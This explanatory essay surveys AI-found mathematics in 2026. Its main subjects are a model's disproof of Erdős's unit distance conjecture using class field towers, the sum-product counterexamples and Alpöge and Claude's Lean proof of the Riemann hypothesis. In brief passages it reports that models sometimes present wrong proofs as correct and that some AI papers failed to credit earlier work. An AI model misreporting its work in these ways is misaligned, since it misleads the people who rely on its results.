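In most number fields, the factors of a prime are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to any single number. Two ideals are of the same kind if their ratio corresponds to a single number, and the class number, h, is the number of kinds. When 2ᵗᶠ choices are sorted into h kinds, at least one kind contains 2ᵗᶠ/h or more of them, and the ratios within that kind give at least 2ᵗᶠ/h numbers of length 1. This helps only if h is much smaller than 2ᵗᶠ.

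A bound on a field's discriminant gives a bound on its class number. The discriminant is a whole number whose prime factors are the primes that ramify, meaning that their factorizations in the field contain a repeated factor. The construction requires the discriminant to grow at most exponentially with the field's degree, but it grows faster in familiar families, such as the fields generated by roots of unity. Number theorists avoid this by building a class field tower, in which they repeatedly enlarge a field without introducing further ramification. The discriminant then grows at most exponentially.

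Some towers stop because no such enlargement is left. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to prove that others never do. The symmetries of a tower form a group, which one can describe by d generators and a list of relations that they satisfy. If the tower stopped, the list would have to contain more than d²/4 relations, so a shorter list proves that the tower is infinite. Making a prime split completely at every level adds relations. According to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which reproduces the model's answer, the model started from a field with only slightly more relations than generators. It then made about d²/100 primes split completely, each of which added three relations. For large d, the total is still below d²/4.

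This makes 2ᵗᶠ larger than h when d is large enough. The number of primes t is about d²/100, while h is at most Hᶠ for a number H whose logarithm grows only about as fast as d log d. Once d is large enough that 2ᵗ is greater than H, the model can fix d and the primes and let f grow.

The remaining step is to turn these numbers into points in the plane. The pairs (a + b√2, a − b√2) form a grid in two dimensions, even though the numbers a + b√2 themselves lie arbitrarily close together. In the same way, each number in the enlarged system becomes a list of f complex numbers, one for each way of choosing among the roots, and these lists form a grid in 2f dimensions. The construction keeps the lists whose entries all lie in discs of a fixed radius, then plots only the first entry of each. No two lists have the same first entry, so each gives a different point. Adding a number of length 1 moves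 every entry by exactly one unit, because the number has length 1 for every choice of roots. If the new list still lies in the discs, the two plotted points are at distance 1. When the radius is large, enough of the new lists do lie in the discs.

Both the number of points and the average number of neighbours grow exponentially with f. The average is therefore at least a fixed positive power of n, whereas in Erdős's grid the exponent approaches 0. The advantage appears only for enormous n. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement made in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

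### How large the exponent is

The model proved that the exponent stays above 1 but did not calculate it. Nine mathematicians whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof published a shorter version that needs only one split prime, 101. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) uses a tower whose group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, just under the limit of 25/4, and obtains an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸.

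Will Sawin, one of the nine, then improved every step and obtained an exponent of 1.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With that exponent, doubling the number of points raises the average number of neighbours by about 1 percent. The reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists further improvements, up to about 1.0358, that people posted online over the following days, often with help from ChatGPT. It also cites Sawin's calculation that this method cannot go beyond about 1.243. The true exponent could still be anything up to 4/3.

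### How the model found it

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and has no system for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Another AI wrote the prompt, which asked for a complete proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. The prompt did not mention number fields or suggest which answer was right. The model's answer takes up about three pages, and an AI grading system rated it as likely correct before any person examined it.

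In this tool transfer, people chose the problem. The model found the tool, class field towers, without anyone suggesting it, and used it successfully.

There is less evidence about how the idea arose. OpenAI published what Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* calls a "rewritten summary" of the model's reasoning, and outside experts have not seen the original. According to the summary, the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, possibly of enormous degree, and the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that the model spent most of its effort trying to refute the conjecture. It quickly tried a wide range of ideas, then became methodical once it reached the one that worked.

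The published proof came from a single attempt, but a company can run many attempts and report only the one that succeeded. OpenAI later measured how often its models succeed with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI reports that the internal model solves the problem about half the time when given the most computing, so the first success was not a fluke. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, also found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could disprove the conjecture after a small hint.

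### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, lists four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet:

- spending significant time on the problem;
- seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
- thinking that other number fields were worth exploring;
- knowing class field theory well enough to see that suitable fields exist.

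Only the last condition is mainly about breadth. The others concern where people direct their effort and what they expect to work. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman met at least two of them. He briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree, and he also thought of letting the degree grow. But he found this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often leads nowhere, and he made no progress.

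Sawin gives a mathematical reason why an expert's first attempt would be discouraging. The expert would naturally replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of one larger field, then take larger and larger numbers from it, as Erdős did. By the prime number theorem for that field, this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid to leading order, whichever field one chooses. Someone who tried this would see no sign that the field matters, and so no reason to try a whole sequence of fields. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and changed the field.

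Before his August essay on what models are good at, Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. If the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct the proof is k bits long, and they then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The first term is 2ᵏ because someone without the hint could try every possible one. There are about a thousand possible hints of 10 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits.

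For this proof, Gowers suggests hints along these lines: look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The last came from Sawin, who thought an expert might need a little more help. The advice to look for a counterexample takes one bit to write down, but it gives more information than that because most people believed the conjecture. Someone 95 percent sure that it was true would gain log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, from learning that it was false. Gowers still thinks the whole sequence of hints is short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, about the number of different distances among n points, would have needed a much longer one.

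His measure depends on who the experts are. Someone who knows class field theory would need only short hints, but a combinatorialist would need much longer ones or a colleague from number theory. By this measure, the proof may be easier for a model that knows both fields.

Melanie Matchett Wood similarly believes that if the people who checked the proof had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and spent as much time on it, they would have found one. But there was no particular reason to gather them or to expect them to agree to take part. Nobody can test her claim now that they have all seen the answer. If she is right, the model's advantage was mainly in trying something that people had no reason to organise.

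### How original it was

Mathematicians had already used these towers outside number theory. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from them, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used them to pack spheres in high dimensions, which led to many further papers. Both problems are naturally high-dimensional, so it makes sense to use a grid from a field of large degree. It was much less obvious that such a grid would help with points in the plane.

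The other main steps also have precedents. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about sorting ideals into classes, for a different purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built infinite towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the construction needs. The model presented its argument about towers as standard. Alon and colleagues found its version unnecessarily subtle.

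Shankar nevertheless concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, is more restrained, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. These judgments differ less than they seem to, because Shankar is praising how the model chose and combined its tools, while Bubeck is talking about the tools themselves. The result is the kind Gangloff expects a model to be able to produce, since it answers a precise question with a counterexample and needs no new concept.

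Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related ideas in the literature. One would assume that a human author didn't know the earlier work, but a model has in some sense seen all of it. Parts of the argument may have come from memory, as with Aletheia's rediscoveries, but the application to unit distances could not have, because nobody had made it before.

### From unit distances to sums and products

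Within days, people used the same idea on another conjecture of Erdős, the sum-product conjecture. It concerns a finite set A of numbers, the set A + A of all sums of two members of A, and the set AA of all products of two members. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has only 7 different sums but 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has only 7 products but 10 sums. The conjecture is that when A is large, at least one of A + A and AA must have close to |A|² members, where |A| is the size of A.

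Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers for which the set of sums and the set of products both have at most |A|^(2 − c) members, where c is a fixed positive number. They sketch how to get a c of at least 0.00000087. The conjecture for whole numbers, which interested Erdős most, is still open.

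Their sets combine two kinds of structure. An interval of whole numbers has few distinct sums, and a sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 8 has few distinct products. Multiplying every member of one by every member of the other had already given sets with slightly fewer sums and products than usual, but powers of 2 spread out too quickly to refute the conjecture. The new construction replaces the powers of 2 with units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers, such as 1 + √2, whose reciprocal is √2 − 1. Products of units are also units, and a field of large degree has very many units within a bounded range. The bounds again stay fixed while the degree grows, and a tower of fields keeps the discriminant from growing too quickly.

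The unit distance disproof prompted the four mathematicians to return to the problem, but the proof was almost entirely their own. Early on, they discussed their ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one short lemma. Bloom, who had already thought about the conjecture a good deal, told New Scientist that once you know something might be possible, "you’re willing to try a bit harder".

In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) later tested how much of this a model could have done by itself. He gave the model the statement that counterexamples exist and asked for a proof. The version he used dated from April, before either disproof was public, and had no web access. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts. The eighth argument had a gap, which the output identified. All seven proofs begin with a sequence of fields of growing degree, although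 Huang had not mentioned number fields. Two don't use units, which makes them substantially different from the human proof.

In Gowers's terms, Huang supplied the first hint, to look for a counterexample, and the model could usually succeed without the others. He notes that one could remove even this hint by asking for a proof in some runs and a disproof in others, which would roughly double the cost. The results are good evidence that a model released before the breakthroughs could already transfer the tool. But people had chosen the problem, and they had reason to because they had noticed that it resembled the unit distance problem.

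Lemley and Chew (2026) later proved, in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, that sets of this type cannot disprove the conjecture if they all come from one fixed field. As with unit distances, the degree of the field must grow.

Sawin found serious obstacles to applying the method to two closely related problems, the unit distance problem in three dimensions and the question that Guth and Katz had nearly settled. In the second, a useful prime factor of size p improves the bound by a factor of only 1 + 1/p, which is too little to make up for the growth of the discriminant. In the original unit distance problem, such a prime factor would roughly double the number of unit distances.

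### Other AI results of 2026

Daniel Litt, who also checked the unit distance proof, wonders how many famous problems have fairly short solutions that depend on another field. He thinks such solutions have been rare historically but expects many more to turn up. Other AI results of 2026 give some indication of how common they are, although most seem to use tools from less distant fields.

Erdős problem 1196 is the clearest other case of a borrowed method. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős, András Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if all the members of such a set are large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over every member a can be at most slightly more than 1. The best bound was about 1.399 until an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the conjecture. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto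 and colleagues, 2026) develops the proof's method.

The method uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. From a number n, the chain moves to n/q with probability log p / log n, where q is a divisor of n and a power of a prime p. From 12, it moves to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.279 each, and to 4 with probability 0.442. These add up to 1 because log 12 = 2 log 2 + log 3. Every number in the chain divides the one before, so the chain contains at most one member of any primitive set. If the chain passes through each number a with probability at least 1/(M a log a), for some constant M, then the sum of 1/(a log a) over any primitive set is at most M. Alexeev and colleagues show that, for large numbers, a suitable chain gives an M only slightly greater than 1.

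This also applies a tool from probability, but the two fields involved are closer than class field towers and plane geometry. The probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, one of the most familiar functions in number theory. Earlier papers had also used a chain implicitly, but they always divided by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. People seem to have overlooked the advantage of making the choice random since a 1935 paper by Erdős. The same method gives a short proof of another Erdős conjecture and settles a corrected version of one by William Banks and Greg Martin. People and models contributed to these results in different proportions.

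OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August and presented results from an internal version of its Astra model. The tokens for finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that each solution came with a Lean proof that had no missing steps.

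Specialists have traced the sources of two of them. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step in constructing a non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The new bound on sphere packing relies on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller has complained about the lack of credit. In both cases, the model seems to have combined recent work on the same subject, whereas the unit distance proof relied on a theory that hardly anyone working on the problem used.

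Two of the other results concern relations between fields in a different way. One extends parallel repetition, a principle from classical complexity theory, to games whose players share quantum resources. Henry Yuen recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he spent a couple of years on that problem as a graduate student. The other disproves Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which stated that certain groups are uniquely determined by the von Neumann algebras built from them. The model showed that the match between these groups and their algebras is less exact than Connes had thought.

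July's best-known result is harder to classify. Epoch AI reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns when a polynomial map has an inverse that is also polynomial. One can check an explicit counterexample with algebra, without theory from other fields, but that reveals little about how the model found it.

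Announced successes like these cannot show how often a model finds a distant tool when it looks for one. Wood warns that they leave out the many times a model has presented a wrong proof as correct. Results on a fixed list of problems give a better idea of the overall success rate. Quanta Magazine reports that in May a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

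## An argument across many fields: the Riemann hypothesis

The unit distance disproof uses one borrowed theory and is about three pages long. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that uses far more of mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Tao, on a first look, thought it drew on much of the Langlands program and of arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On Gowers's account, an argument with so many parts should be very hard to find by trying one idea after another. An old analogy between whole numbers and polynomials helped Alpöge and Claude.

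### What the hypothesis states

The sum that defines the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, converges when the real part of s is greater than 1. As Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains, Euler found that it is also a product with one factor for each prime:

1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The factor for 2 expands to 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and the others expand similarly. Multiplying them together gives the term 1/nˢ exactly once for each whole number n, because every whole number factors into primes in only one way. The function extends smoothly to every other s except 1 in only one way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

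Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as a guarantee that primes never stray too far from their expected distribution. For example, the standard estimate predicts 50,849,235 primes up to a billion, which is 1,701 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error there is at most about 26,000, and that the limit for primes up to x grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

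The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar sums with repeating coefficients. One is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which becomes Leibniz's series for π/4 at s = 1. These functions help count the primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a given number, such as remainder 1 when divided by 4.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, not as a readable paper. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such code: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Torres, the checks that the Lean and Mathlib communities reported on 21 November correspond to these questions. Two programs confirmed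 that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's tests. Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the argument greatly.

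On the same day that Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Weil's three languages

In March 1940, André Weil wrote to his sister, the philosopher Simone Weil, from a prison in Rouen, where he was awaiting trial for failing to report for military service. He described three parts of mathematics as one text in three languages, of which mathematicians had only fragments. The first is the theory of whole numbers and number fields, the second is a theory of polynomials whose coefficients are remainders modulo a prime p, and the third is Riemann's theory of surfaces. A mathematician who can read a passage in one language can try to reconstruct it in another.

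The first two languages correspond roughly as follows:

| Whole numbers | Polynomials modulo p |
|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Polynomials that do not factor |
| The logarithm of a number | The degree of a polynomial |
| Number fields | Curves such as y² = x³ + ax + b modulo p |
| A prime divides a number several times | A polynomial has a repeated zero |
| No obvious counterpart | Differentiation |

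Modulo 2, for instance, there are 1,024 polynomials of degree 10, and 99 of them do not factor. The analogue of the usual estimate for primes is 1,024/10 = 102.4. The error is 3.4, well below √1,024 = 32. For plain polynomials the error is always smaller than the square root of the number of polynomials, and their zeta function has no zeros.

Curves modulo p have more interesting zeta functions. For an elliptic curve, each zero s gives a solution T = pˢ of

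T² − a_p T + p = 0,

and s has real part ½ exactly when T has length √p. The curve y² + y = x³ − x² has a₇ = −2, so the equation modulo 7 is T² + 2T + 7 = 0. Its solutions are −1 ± √6i, whose squared length is 1 + 6 = 7, as it should be. In general, the solutions have length √p exactly when a_p satisfies Hasse's bound, which is therefore the Riemann hypothesis for elliptic curves modulo p.

Weil announced a proof for all curves modulo p within weeks of the letter. He needed several more years to complete it because he first had to rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry.

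### Stepanov's argument

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a much more elementary proof for curves of the form y² = f(x). To bound the number of points, he counted the values of x modulo p for which f(x) is a nonzero square, since each gives two points. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at least m times over at every such x. (The polynomial (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2, meaning it and its first two derivatives are zero there.) A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so the number of these x values is at most the degree divided by m.

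Stepanov could keep the degree to about mp/2 + Am² + Bp, where A and B depend only on the degree of f. Dividing by m gives a bound of

p/2 + Am + Bp/m.

The expected number is p/2, so the other two terms are the error. If p is about 10,000 and A and B are both 1, then m = 1 gives an error of about 10,000, which is useless, while m = 100 gives only 200. The best m is always around √p, which makes the error a multiple of √p as well. The same argument for non-squares gives a bound in the other direction. Repeating the argument over larger finite fields turns this rough bound into the exact one that the Riemann hypothesis requires.

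Part of this has a well-known counterpart for whole numbers. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 objects from 20, and 184,756 = 2² × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19. Every prime between 10 and 20 appears because it divides 20! but not 10!. In the same way, every prime between n and 2n divides the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. This number is less than 4ⁿ, so the product of those primes is too. The product actually grows roughly like 2.718ⁿ, so the bound is useful but far too weak for the Riemann hypothesis.

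To improve it in Stepanov's way, one would want numbers that are fairly small yet divisible by primes many times. Stepanov used derivatives to control repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the announcement in which Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of Stepanov's and identifies the lack of an obvious derivative as the difficulty.

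### From an upper bound on primes to the zeros

The new proof also starts from an upper bound. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, gives the quantity it bounds as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over n up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the expected size of the sum. At y = 10 the sum is 9.1145 and the other terms come to −7.2537, so G is 1.8608. Under the Riemann hypothesis, G stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is 1.8379. Here the difference is 0.0229 and the limit is about 0.146.

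Each zero with real part β contributes a wave to G whose height grows like y^β. At y = 10²⁰, for example, y^0.6 is 100 times as large as √y, so a zero with real part 0.6 would eventually produce a wave much higher than the hypothesis allows. Since a wave that goes down also comes back up, an upper bound on G is enough to exclude such zeros. The bound only has to hold in windows from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y, because a fixed zero's wave rises and falls many times in such a window once Y is large enough. In these windows, the proof bounds suitable combinations of G and its analogues for Dirichlet L-functions by y^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small positive ε.

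This excludes zeros to the right of the line. The zeta function also has a symmetry relating its values at s and 1 − s, so any zero to the left would have a matching zero to the right. This excludes zeros to the left as well.

### Chains of theta lifts

The upper bound is the difficult part. Its proof uses theta functions, the simplest of which is 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, with squares as exponents. In the square of this series, the coefficient of q⁶⁵ is 16, the number of ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares. The same count gave the 16 neighbours in Erdős's grid. Theta functions have symmetries like those of modular forms, and Riemann used one in 1859 to prove the symmetry between s and 1 − s.

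A theta lift uses a theta function in several variables to turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into an automorphic form for another. In the new proof, a chain of these lifts serves the same purpose as Stepanov's repeated zeros. The 9 October entry in Alpöge's timeline shows how repeated divisibility can arise. For an elliptic curve with extra symmetry, such as y² = x³ + 4x, the a-th derivative of a theta function gives a number that certain primes p divide about a/p times. For that curve, they are primes that do not factor in the Gaussian integers, such as 3 and 7. The weights y/n in G have the same form as a/p, which suggests how a limit on the size of such a number would limit a weighted sum over primes.

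Alpöge and Claude first obtained the equivalent of a double zero, and then saw that more lifts would give higher multiplicities. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or a million when X is 10¹².

The guide lists two other main tools. One is the theory of Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, which Wiles used for modular forms. The other is a set of bounds on Galois cohomology like those in Iwasawa theory. The Selmer groups that Wiles had to bound are part of Galois cohomology.

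No one has yet written the whole argument in a form that people can easily follow. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, works through the simplest case in full and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, but doesn't prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation from a one-sided average over primes, but leaves the arithmetic bound unproved. Both explain the route from the bound to the zeros much more clearly than the bound itself.

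Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist, is well placed to explain the missing part. His research includes the existence of Galois representations associated with automorphic forms, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Jack Thorne FRS*. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into his talk in Cambridge on 1 December.

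### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge's announcement is the main evidence of who did what. He had planned since he was a student to work on the problem eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. His timeline begins on 6 October with a determinant argument that Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI, and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He also had a new proof, using Fourier analysis, of Weil's theorem and of Pierre Deligne's extension of it to higher dimensions. The proof depended only on the sign of one term.

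He says he had them combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, apparently these two, and then guided them to the right analogous situation. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is the length of the chain, for which Claude suggested √X. He expected this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he added, "what else could it be?"

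Both reactions make sense. Stepanov's best multiplicity is about √p, so anyone who took the analogy literally would guess √X. But that requires a chain of theta lifts whose length grows without limit, and number theorists normally use only one or a few. Claude either followed the analogy further than a person would have dared or found the same length by calculation, and it is unclear from the announcement which it did.

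Alpöge says there were dozens of such moments. He also says that he has little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger groups involved, and that parts of his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that might make no sense. He doesn't make clear who first thought of theta lifts, writing only that the earlier ideas "led us to examine" chains of them. An expert reading a complete record of the conversations could probably divide the credit more precisely than he does.

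Even so, people contributed much more to the Riemann proof than to the unit distance disproof, where an AI wrote the prompt and the model chose the tool. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A person chose the problem, the analogy and the setting for the Riemann proof. Claude seems to have supplied most of the technical skill and at least one decisive idea.

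### Measuring how many fields a proof uses

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador tried to measure whether proofs found with AI span more fields than human proofs do. With Claude's help, he compared five proofs written in Lean. Two were found with AI: the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in finite time when an outside force pushes it. The three human proofs were those of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao proved in 2023.

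Zador divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers according to their titles and topics. He then assigned each Lean file to a field using the file's name and the names of the results in it, and each step of a proof took the field of its file. From this he calculated two numbers:

- **Fields covered** is the effective number of fields over which the steps are spread. It is 2 if the steps are split evenly between two fields, and closer to 1 if nearly all of them are in one.
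- **Dependencies across fields** is the percentage of links between steps, where one step uses another, that join different fields.

The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29 percent, ahead of Fermat's Last Theorem and the other three. This agrees with what specialists said about its breadth, but it is a weak comparison between AI and human proofs. There are only five proofs, about very different subjects, and a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have needed just as many fields.

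Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated everything. For Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, he assigned fields more roughly, from file names alone, so the comparison with Wiles's proof is particularly uncertain.

Labelling the files is difficult too. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* uses a different classifier, based on the definitions and theorems each file mentions, and its labels agree with a language model's only about half the time. Labelling errors could easily inflate the second measure. Suppose every file in a proof belongs to one field, but a tenth of them are wrongly labelled as belonging to many other fields. Nearly a fifth of the links between files would then appear to cross fields. How the code is divided into files also matters, because links within a file never count as crossing fields. One could test this by measuring the original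 Riemann proof and Sernau's shortened version in the same way. If the results differed greatly, the measure would depend largely on how the code was written.

### Tao's forecasts

In March 2026, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel why mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes him as "pretty sure" that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". In October, according to Zador, Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make any progress on the problem and that doing so would need something beyond current AI. He suggested that people and AI together might get further around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks after the podcast.

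Many others also misjudged the timing. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the site Metaculus, like Tao, expected it later: in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement.

Tao's view of what a proof would need has held up better. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof required no new kind of mathematics. That leaves Tao's other possibility, a new connection, and using theta lifts in place of repeated zeros is a good candidate. But the areas involved were already partly connected. Riemann had linked theta functions to the zeta function, and number theorists had been translating between whole numbers and curves modulo p for generations. In March, Tao listed two requirements without saying that AI could not meet either, so the proof contradicts his October forecast much more clearly than his March remark.

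### Search and analogy

Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further through the possible moves than a person could. He describes a proof as a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and thinks no person can search it as widely as an AI that has learned from every field's literature.

The size of the original proof is a poor basis for this comparison. Its 17 million lines contain the path that Alpöge and Claude ended up with, and little information about how many others they tried. Sernau's version also shows that the same development could be more than 200 times shorter. Routine steps can make a proof long even when the search for it was short, and finding a short proof can take a very long search.

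The announcement instead describes a search with a fairly specific target. Alpöge and Claude were looking for something for whole numbers that behaved like a repeated zero. Stepanov's proof showed what it should achieve, because in that proof the error shrinks in a known way as the multiplicity grows. The analogy thus suggested which partial results were worth pursuing, and so partly supplied the "nose" that Gowers found lacking in language models. This is why finding the equivalent of a double zero was encouraging, even though it was nowhere near enough to prove the theorem.

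Earlier work on the zeros could advance more mechanically, by raising the percentage proven to be simple and to lie on the critical line. A talk announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics describes a result by an internal version of Claude that puts this figure above 67.25 percent. A system built to improve a score would naturally keep trying to raise it. The November proof came instead from asking what one step of an old argument would mean for whole numbers.

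Search may still have been essential to carrying out that plan. Alpöge describes getting through "incredible confusion", and according to the timeline, he and Claude switched to a different function of the primes on 20 October. Claude could try constructions from areas that Alpöge had not mastered, and no one has published how many of them failed. The comparison with Deep Blue therefore fits some of the technical work better than it fits the choice of what to look for.

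The proof is also hard to classify under Gangloff's distinction between a plug and a gap. The link looks like a plug because Weil's dictionary already connected the two sides. But the dictionary had no entry for differentiation, and supplying one took a new construction, as in a gap, though apparently one built from existing tools. If mathematicians can extract a compact idea from the chains of theta lifts and use it on other problems, that idea will meet Gangloff's rule of thumb for a new concept. They will then have to decide how much of the idea was Claude's.

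## Could a widely read AI have found the links behind Wiles's proof?

In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, a person chose the analogy and Claude worked out much of it. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem involved more separate steps, and we know fairly well what mathematicians could read and calculate before each one. Some of these steps look well within the abilities of 2026 AI systems, but others do not.

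| Step | Already available | What one could compute | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curves with forms (1955) | Hasse's conjecture, Hecke's theorem, Eichler's first example | a_p for small primes, coefficients of forms of low level | A reason to compare them |
| Weil's exact statement (1967) | Hecke's theorem for level 1, and Shimura's conjecture by word of mouth | The number of forms at each level | A version of Hecke's theorem for higher levels, and the rule that level equals conductor |
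| Attaching a curve to a Fermat solution (around 1970) | The theory of points of finite order | Formulas for the curve's discriminant | The idea of using the equation's terms to build a cubic |
| Suspecting that the curve is not modular (1985) | Hellegouarch's work, the modularity conjecture, Mazur's theorems | The same formulas, but no actual example | A reason to connect the curve with modularity |
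| Ribet's theorem (1986) | Serre's precise conjectures, in a letter | Congruences such as the one between levels 33 and 11 | A proof |
| R = T (1991–94) | Mazur's deformation theory, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, results in commutative algebra | Both rings in small examples | A test for R = T and a way to apply it |

### Modularity by reading or by computing

Taniyama's question almost has the form that Swanson looked for in medicine. A system that had read Hasse's conjecture and Hecke's theorem could have combined them. It might then have rejected the result, because Hecke's theorem, strictly applied, covered no elliptic curve. A system that used Lean to remove every false step would have removed this one. Recognizing that a failed argument is nearly right takes something more like Gowers's "nose" than wide reading.

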